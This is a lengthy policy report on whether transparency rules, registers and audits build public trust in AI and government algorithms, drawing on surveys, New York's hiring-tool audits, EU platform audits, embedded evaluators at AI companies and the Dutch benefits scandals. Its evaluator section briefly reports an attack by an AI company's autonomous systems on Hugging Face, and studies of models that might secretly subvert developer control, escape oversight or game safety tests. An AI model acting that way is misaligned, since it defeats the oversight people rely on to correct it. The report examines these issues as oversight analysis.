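In addition, most people who think the rules on AI are adequate don't know of any. In the same survey, 83 per cent knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43 per cent considered the existing rules adequate. Even if everybody who knew of a rule thought the rules adequate, about 26 per cent of people were satisfied without knowing of any. The EU's AI Act had been in force for several months by then, but people in the countries it covers were no more aware of AI rules, or satisfied with them, than people in other rich countries. This shows that the public may notice little when a government adopts a law, but it isn't a fair test of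 the Act's effects, because its first obligations didn't apply until February 2025.

A better test is whether trust changes when belief in safeguards changes. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, so they could compare averages over time but not track individuals. On a scale from 1 to 7, the perceived adequacy of safeguards stayed at 4.0 overall, while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0. Both declined in Germany, which is consistent with the model. But in South Korea perceived adequacy rose from 3.4 to 4.0 and willingness to rely on AI didn't change. In Japan perceived adequacy rose slightly and willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.0 to 3.3. Across the 17 countries, the changes in the two averages correlate at only about 0.3, calculated from the study's rounded figures, and with so few countries that could be chance. Among individuals in the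 later survey, perceived adequacy and trust correlated at 0.67.

### Trust in the regulator

In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. The share with little or none was 67 per cent, up from 62 per cent in August 2024. The changes within each party were larger. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, that share rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Federal AI policy also changed, and the two parties may have judged it differently. But supporters of both parties lived under the same rules, so the quality of those rules can't by itself explain why their confidence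 moved in opposite directions.

Opinions of foreign regulators follow a similar pattern. Across 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The EU has the most comprehensive AI law of the three, but the law may not explain the higher trust, because people who viewed the EU, the United States or China favourably were also more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Among the EU members surveyed, trust in the EU as an AI regulator was lowest in France, Greece, Italy and Poland, although the same Act covers them all. People's trust in their own country to regulate AI ranged from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India, which had no dedicated AI law at the time.

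Rules could still build trust. A regulator that visibly catches bad systems for ten years might improve people's opinion of the whole government. But at first, people will judge a new disclosure requirement by what they already think of whoever wrote it. If residents think the city treats poor people as suspects, they'll probably read its notice about the fraud score in that light.

### More use and less trust

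The European Commission's 2020 White Paper called lack of trust a main factor holding back the uptake of AI. The Melbourne comparison, which covers 17 countries, five of them in the EU, allows a rough check of this claim because its first survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT.

| Country | Employees using AI at work, 2022 | 2024 | Willingness to rely on AI (1 to 7), 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
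| Estonia | 53% | 69% | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Finland | 56% | 57% | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| France | 40% | 57% | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Germany | 41% | 50% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Netherlands | 31% | 49% | 4.0 | 3.6 |

AI use rose in all five countries, though barely in Finland, but willingness to rely on it did not rise in any of them. Across the 17 countries, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent, while the share of people willing to rely on it fell from 52 to 43 per cent. The researchers asked about use slightly differently in the two years, so the exact increase is uncertain.

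More recent American surveys show a similar pattern. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33 per cent who had ever used one in August 2024. In the 2026 survey, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 71 per cent expected it to make their personal information less secure. Adults under 30 were more likely than people over 50 to use chatbots, but also more likely to expect AI to harm society (48 per cent compared with 37 per cent). *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that worry about the speed of AI has since grown.

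Not every survey shows a steady decline. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people in Ipsos' surveys who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. The share then fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed again in 2026. Perceived benefits aren't the same as trust, but these figures are a reason not to treat one trend as worldwide opinion.

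People use chatbots and AI office tools without trusting them, so trust isn't strictly necessary for adoption, but more trust could still lead more people to use AI. In the Melbourne data, trust and use have a correlation of 0.48, although using AI may also lead people to trust it. Among the 51 per cent of American adults who don't use chatbots, 45 per cent told Gottfried and colleagues that distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a major reason, which is about 23 per cent of all adults. Privacy was a major reason for 54 per cent of non-users, and lack of interest for 60 per cent. People could give several reasons, and some may have lost interest because of their distrust, but making chatbots more trustworthy wouldn't persuade people who have no use for them.

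Much of the growth looks like reliance without trust, which is possible because Lee and See treat reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude. A person who asks a chatbot to draft an email and then reads the draft risks little. Others take more risk. About two-thirds of the employees in the Melbourne study had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and half felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. Convenience and pressure at work can evidently lead people to rely on AI even when they don't trust it.

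This weakens the economic argument for transparency rules but may strengthen the argument from safety. People who use AI before they trust it lose some protection that caution would give them against bad systems, so they need somebody else to check those systems. The spread of chatbots is also little evidence of whether the public would tolerate a fraud score, because people can stop using a chatbot but can't opt out of being scored.

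### The limits of asking

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI. In all five, more Americans held negative views than positive ones, but the wording of the question clearly affected the answers. When Pew offered a middle option, 37 per cent took it, and only 9 per cent said they were more excited than concerned. Polls therefore seem to measure the direction of opinion more reliably than its exact level.

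Reported levels of trust can differ a great deal between surveys taken within days of each other. In late March 2025, Pew found that 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively". In an Ipsos survey conducted over an overlapping period, according to Stanford HAI, 31 per cent trusted their government to do so "responsibly". The surveys differed in both wording and sample, so comparing one with the other could suggest a 13-point rise or fall in trust even if trust had not changed.

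It's also uncertain what people have in mind when they answer. Gottfried and colleagues asked people which type of AI they thought of first. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, followed by robots and science fiction at 8 per cent. No category on the published list covers decisions by public authorities. In the Melbourne study, 47 per cent didn't know that social media uses AI. Low trust in "AI" is therefore weak evidence about trust in a benefits system that most respondents have never heard of.

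Answers about what would make people trust AI are also predictions. It is easy to agree, and few people will tell a pollster that they don't care who is accountable. In the Belgian experiments, assurances of this kind hardly raised trust. The comparison isn't exact, because those assurances were promises about particular projects, while the Melbourne questions concern safeguards already in place. Still, if the answers are accurate predictions, 84 per cent agreement is hard to reconcile with such a small effect.

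Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people in the 17 countries who said such assurances would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72 to 80 per cent. People probably wanted more reassurance because they had become more worried, as Gillespie and colleagues suggest, so the rise may not mean that a government would gain more trust by announcing new safeguards.

Respondents also didn't have to weigh the eight conditions against possible drawbacks, such as slower payments when a fraud score is audited or slightly lower accuracy when a system must give a full explanation. People can give less cautious answers when they face such trade-offs. In a survey for Google in 21 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that people preferred advances through AI to protecting the industries it affects.

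The survey answers are better evidence of what people think an organisation owes them than of how they will feel once they get it. If 84 per cent want a human to be able to overrule the system, the benefits office has a good reason to provide one, even if doing so does not increase the cleaner's trust in the office.

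## What happens when transparency and audit rules are put into practice

Several transparency and audit rules have been in force long enough for outsiders to check whether people get the safeguards they tell pollsters they want. Often they don't, or nobody can tell. Governments leave many systems out of their registers, few New York employers have posted an audit of their hiring tools, and the city's inspectors missed apparent breaches. Some audits have led to real improvements, and a randomised trial of pollution audits in India helps explain why others haven't. Hardly anyone has measured how these schemes affected public trust.

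### Registers of government systems

Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 organisations. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and a reader can't tell whether the rest use no AI or haven't reported any.

An entry typically names the system, its developer and its main users, and describes its data and intended results. About 86 per cent of the systems are for internal use, but internal systems can still affect the public. The benefits office's fraud score would probably count as internal, since only caseworkers see it, yet it can stop someone's payments. Some of the Canadian tools could also greatly affect individuals. The employment department uses machine learning to find insurance cases that it needn't recalculate, and the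 border agency has a tool that flags high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data.

The entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, and many don't mention the possibility of error. Nearly a quarter don't specify how the system uses data. Das and colleagues conclude that the register lets people see systems without helping them contest decisions. That's a fair criticism from the applicant's point of view, because knowing who built the fraud score wouldn't help her correct a change of address.

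However, the study covers only the register. Canada publishes impact assessments separately under its Directive, so some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. The register also included systems that departments were still developing, 44 per cent of the total, so a journalist or campaign group could ask questions before those systems affected anyone.

The Dutch register shows how much a voluntary scheme can miss. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 public organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, only 5 per cent of which were in the national register. The organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. Most of the omissions from the register broke no rule. The Court could count them only because it asked the organisations directly, which an ordinary reader of the register can't do.

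The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing records of algorithmic systems. In February 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments whose systems significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. By January 2025 only 33 records had been published. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress and said the government had a long way to go if it wanted openness to strengthen public trust. The requirement is policy, not law, so a department that publishes nothing faces no fine.

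A legal duty to report algorithmic tools doesn't ensure a complete list if nobody checks it. New York City's agencies must report their tools every year, and in March 2026 they reported a record number. But City & State (2026) describes a state audit that faulted the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. The record number could mean that agencies are using more tools or that they are reporting them more honestly.

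A register's purpose also matters. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026), two specialists in corporate reporting advise AI companies to decide who will read a disclosure and what decision it should help them make. The same advice would help governments. Canada wanted its register to help departments avoid duplicating each other's work. A list of names, suppliers and purposes may do that well, but an applicant would need an error rate and an address for complaints.

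None of these governments seems to have measured whether public trust in it rose after it opened a register. In the Melbourne survey, 83 per cent of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their country, so probably few people have consulted a register. Registers are more likely to affect trust when journalists or campaigners report what they find in them, and those reports could lower it.

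### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers and employment agencies to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also notify candidates and post a summary of the audit, including impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), and each further day of use can count as another.

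To test compliance with the law, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

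The missing notices don't prove that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. Some might not use such a tool at all, and the city's rules cover only tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other factor or uses to overrule a human judgement. An employer that treats a CV score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to disclose that decision.

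The true rate of compliance therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, which nobody knows. If 5 per cent did, about 20 should have posted an audit, and 18 reports would mean nearly full compliance. If 30 per cent did, about 117 should have posted one, and compliance would be roughly 15 per cent. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because the absence of a report has no clear meaning. Requiring employers that don't use a covered tool to say so publicly would remove much of this ambiguity, because others could then check the claim.

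The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes a review by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one breach. The comptroller's staff found 17 potential breaches among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

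The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in those two years. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, about three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right agency. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists. The comptroller's summary, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that the department had the most trouble finding breaches when employers disclosed nothing. When enforcement depends on complaints, employers that hide their use of these tools are therefore the least likely to face it.

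Even an employer that complies fully may not have to change anything, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Discrimination law still applies, and a rejected applicant might use the figure in a lawsuit. That possibility makes the published audit more useful, but it also gives an employer that is unsure whether the law covers its tool a reason to decide that it doesn't.

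Audits that satisfy the law can also differ greatly in depth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audits described in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* added checks of how a company governs its tool and assesses its risks, because the auditors thought that calculating ratios alone would miss too much. A job seeker comparing two employers' summaries may not notice that one audit was more thorough than the other.

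No survey appears to have tracked whether New York's job seekers have come to trust hiring software more since 2023. The law is very unlikely to have changed the views of applicants who never learned that software had screened them.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of New York's problems. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission publishes the list of services that must comply, so a missing report would be a breach. Auditors examine how a service moderates content, recommends posts and assesses the risks it poses to society, and the company must give them the data and explanations they need.

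For each duty, the auditor's verdict is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the audit isn't fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. It then has to publish the audit report and its response, though it may remove confidential information. A New York employer, by contrast, can post a bad result and carry on without comment.

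The Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023, and their audit reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits and gave several services negative verdicts on some duties. They sometimes declined to reach a conclusion about duties that the Commission was already investigating, which may have been prudent but left gaps where an independent opinion would have been most interesting.

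The auditors also had to apply vague standards. They could check fairly easily whether a platform's advertising archive contained the required details, but it is much harder to judge whether a company has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against a risk to teenagers' mental health. Companies give auditors their internal compliance benchmarks, and an auditor without a better one may end up checking whether a company met its own targets.

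The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, and in December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros over a misleading verification badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. It had opened the case in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audits came out. The audits therefore didn't prompt the case, though they may have given the Commission more evidence.

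Many of the reports run to hundreds of pages, so few users are likely to read them. If the audits have affected users' trust at all, they have probably done so through changes to the services or news of the fine.

### A public score for AI companies

The companies that make the largest AI models have faced softer pressure from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which no law requires them to do well on. Since 2023, researchers led from Stanford University have used the index to give each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. These cover the data and computing power behind a model, its risks and how people use it.

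| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

Scores rose in 2024, which suggested that public grading was working. The researchers had asked each company to submit a report, and many included information they had never published before. By the 2025 edition, however, Meta's score had fallen from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral's from 55 to 18. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

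Some of that fall occurred because the researchers made the questions tougher and graded several companies for the first time. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could have lost points. Still, the 2024 gains evidently didn't lead to steady progress. A company that stops cooperating with a voluntary index risks only some bad publicity.

The index measures disclosure, so a score of 95 doesn't mean IBM's models are safer or that people trust them more. It would be useful to know whether customers take notice of the scores.

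### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary promises to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The promises followed an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, had started work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would show the material to evaluators who could publish their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR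 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive information.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, introduced four groups with separate tasks. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research is investigating whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, and Goodfire is studying the models' internals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the conditions for this work.

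| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people with company equipment and workspace | Apollo has six people for four months; Transluce has six weeks on site |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Whatever each assessment needs, such as model versions, source code, training data and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Part of Anthropic's stated aim for embedded evaluators | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
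| Veto | None | None on conclusions, but Apollo can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for sensitive information | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | The groups publish independently, and OpenAI can ask for a delay |

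Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's terms differed from its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objected that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

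Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire does plan to publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI's narrower scope may have one benefit. Apollo will test four claims that are specific enough to be proved wrong, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' control and that models haven't tried to do so during internal use. An evaluator with full access but no particular question could spend four months and find little that anyone could act on.

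Anthropic's terms have already been tested. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

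METR also disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This suggests that the company really had no veto. But readers who want to know why METR reached its conclusions have to rely largely on its judgement, which may be enough for those who already respect METR but gives others little to go on.

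When access is voluntary, a company can also choose its examiners. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing in September, a few weeks before METR's team arrived.

### Audits that led to changes

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports may have changed what the company tells the public. In May 2026, METR published its original review of part of the February report alongside an updated one. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the update (METR, 2026).

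Auditors can sometimes get results without inside access or official power. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of three companies' programs for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women.

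Nobody assigned companies to the audit at random, so other differences could explain part of this gap. The gap is still good evidence that publishing results can work when they are embarrassing, easy to understand and attached to a company's name. These companies also had customers who could go elsewhere, whereas a software company with a long contract at a benefits office has less to fear from bad results.

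A bad audit result is harder to dismiss when the standard was set in advance. The Netherlands Court of Audit published its requirements for government algorithms in 2021 and applied them to nine algorithms the following year, finding that six failed at least one basic requirement. Anyone could see what the Court had tested and compare the ministries' results. Diakopoulos adds that a company has less room to dispute what an audit's findings mean for its responsibility when the audit's methods are hard to criticise.

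There is no established standard for auditing the most advanced AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of auditing because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers haven't settled how to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the existing tests. In an earlier note, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR stated that it hadn't meant to claim to have audited anything.

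The timing of access matters as well as its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the fault behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo offers such evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. If a company uses a model internally for months before release, an inspection just before release comes too late to prevent anything that went wrong in those months.

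The best evidence about who should pay auditors comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomised trial there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Under the usual system, the factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements rechecked.

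Auditors in the reformed group were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the fairness of a fraud score, but auditors with more discretion probably have more room to please a client.

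Most AI audits still work like the old system in Gujarat, with the audited company paying the auditor. Platforms pay for their audits under the Digital Services Act, although the Act limits how long they can use the same auditor and what else the auditor may sell them. Anthropic is similarly paying the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have reasons beyond the fee to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

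### Cost and confidentiality

Companies object that audits are expensive. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros would need another 6,000 to 7,000 euros of work to comply, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for verification, or about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value in total. A study for the Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up and about 71,000 euros a year to maintain it.

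These were forecasts, and few companies have published what they spent. The fixed costs are the more serious problem for small firms. A company that spends 330,000 euros and sells its fraud score to five cities has to recover 66,000 euros from each, while a competitor with 500 customers would need only 660. Strict audit rules could therefore leave public authorities with fewer suppliers, and those suppliers would find it easier to avoid answering difficult questions.

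Failures cost money too. The Dutch government, for example, had to compensate students for DUO's discriminatory algorithm. Routine checks can also become cheaper. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* describes how an auditing firm built software to automate the tests that New York requires. This was possible partly because the law specifies the minimum tests, so a clear standard may save companies money as well as make results comparable.

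Few people have the skills to audit the most advanced models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Few nonprofits or regulators could match that, which is an argument for letting companies pay for audits as long as somebody else chooses the auditor.

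Confidentiality problems are harder to solve with money. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, and it involves safety as well as profit if faster competition makes everyone less careful. But it is a stronger reason to withhold the evidence from the public than from a public body that can protect secrets.

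On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In her letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company keeps under review.

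Byrne (2026), in a reply also headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote the same day that commercial secrecy doesn't rule out showing the report to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in its ruling on the Austrian credit score, but it could order the credit agency to show the material to an authority or court. Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily, under terms that let the company decide which evidence others would see.

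## What cases of opaque systems show about lost trust

People in the Netherlands and Australia lost income, and some lost their homes, because of automated systems that officials didn't explain to them. Surveys show that the Dutch tax authority lost public trust. It is much harder to show that secrecy was the reason, because the authorities also made unfair decisions, were slow to admit it and gave people no good way to correct mistakes.

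Most of the systems weren't AI in today's sense, either. Of the five main cases, only the Dutch childcare model and Amsterdam's welfare model clearly learned from data.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents advances towards childcare and used a risk model to help choose which claims to check. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the model adjusted itself as it processed more cases, so it used machine learning. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

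A civil servant had to review each claim that the model flagged, but didn't learn why the claim's score was high. Amnesty International found that, for years, parents whom the authority had labelled as fraudsters got no answer when they asked what they had done wrong. The government also gave parliament incomplete and incorrect information. From 2018, a lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws made the wrongful accusations widely known.

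Between 2004 and 2019, tens of thousands of parents had to repay large sums of childcare benefit, sometimes everything they had ever received, and sometimes because of a tiny mistake. Marriages broke up, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The model affected who came under suspicion, but it didn't set the penalty. Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English* describes a benefits law that made little allowance for hardship, and an office that paid advances without checking them and sometimes asked questions only years later. Even with a completely transparent model, a parent with a missing receipt could have owed the full amount.

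In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that the Dutch government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law (The Loop's *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal*), and the cabinet resigned the next month. The members of a second inquiry, which reported in February 2024, wrote that "a government that does not see people loses trust."

The benefits office has asked recipients to rate its performance out of ten since 2010, so this case has figures from before and after. The figures below come from Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs* (2024).

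| Year | Average mark from recipients | Share giving 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.10 | 31% |
| 2019 | 6.64 | 17% |
| 2020 | 6.50 | 22% |
| 2021 | 6.03 | 31% |
| 2022 | 6.27 | 26% |
| 2023 | 6.05 | 29% |

The mark fell by 0.6 points between 2019 and 2021 and had not recovered by 2023. But it had been almost as low in 2015, before most people had heard of the scandal, and then rose for four years while the authority was still pursuing innocent parents. Secrecy seems to have protected the authority's reputation while it lasted. If so, part of the later fall was a loss of trust that the authority hadn't deserved.

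In 2023, recipients rated how well eight descriptions fitted the office, and "transparent" scored lowest, at 2.63 out of 5. The survey can't show that secrecy troubled them more than anything else, because between 2019 and 2021 recipients also came to see the office as less reliable, careful and credible.

The pandemic makes all Dutch figures from these years hard to interpret. *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie* (Snel, Engbersen and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of people who trusted the national government fell from 69 per cent in April 2020 to 29 per cent in September 2021. The researchers linked this mainly to growing discontent with pandemic policy. Trust fell about as much among people with a migration background as among others, although the benefits scandal had hit migrant families especially hard. The analysis didn't include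 views of the scandal, so the scandal may still have contributed to the fall.

*Resultaten Fiscale Monitor 2022*, a survey by the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst), shows that citizens' belief that the authority treats people fairly and respectfully dropped sharply between 2019 and 2020. Yet trust in parliament and politicians peaked in 2020, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*. General disillusionment with the state therefore can't easily explain the drop, and the scandal probably does. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that an opaque system reduced trust in an authority. The survey covered people who had filed a tax return, not just benefit recipients, so the loss of trust extended well beyond the victims.

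The loss of trust also lasted. In 2022, 32 per cent of citizens agreed that the Dutch tax authority, Belastingdienst, treats people with respect, and 30 per cent disagreed. The score private taxpayers gave it rose from 5.9 to 6.2 in 2024, but Belastingdienst reports that their trust fell again in 2025, and that a change in how it measures trust doesn't fully explain the fall.

People's own accounts of what changed their minds are less reliable. Kanne and Driessen (2021), in *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties*, polled 1,448 Dutch adults six weeks after the cabinet resigned. Of these, 71 per cent said the scandal had harmed their trust in government, compared with 51 per cent for earthquakes caused by gas extraction and 36 per cent for the pandemic. But since February 2018, trust in ministers had risen from 45 to 49 per cent, and trust in members of parliament from 43 to 49 per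 cent. The pandemic may have boosted trust enough to hide a loss. Or some people may have said the scandal harmed their trust because they wanted to condemn it.

The compensation has since become controversial too. The government first expected several thousand victims but has paid 44,000 people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved, that at least 20,000 of them weren't really victims and that the finance ministry had paid them despite warnings from officials (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). No published poll seems to have measured how this news or other recent cases affected trust, so there is no example from 2025 or 2026 to compare with the older ones.

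### SyRI and the model a court couldn't check

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, let Dutch municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authority combine their records to look for fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that didn't qualify. The system gave points for each warning sign, and more points for less likely ones. If someone's total passed a cut-off, analysts looked at the file and could issue a risk report.

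The state described SyRI's model as a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts, which would make it a set of rules rather than machine learning. The court couldn't confirm this because the state refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators even during the case, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The authorities didn't have to tell residents individually that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. A report could stay in a register for two years, and residents could ask whether there was one about them, but few would know to ask.

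The law behind SyRI was public, and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had raised concerns in 2014, so exposing the system did not require a leak. Privacy groups took the Dutch state to court, and the country's largest trade union joined them. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says Rotterdam and several other municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

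The harm is less certain than in the childcare case. The court knew of only five SyRI projects, all in what officials called problem districts, and it didn't identify anyone the system had wrongly accused. But it saw a risk that SyRI would connect fraud with poverty or a migration background. Without access to the model, outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards against this were good enough.

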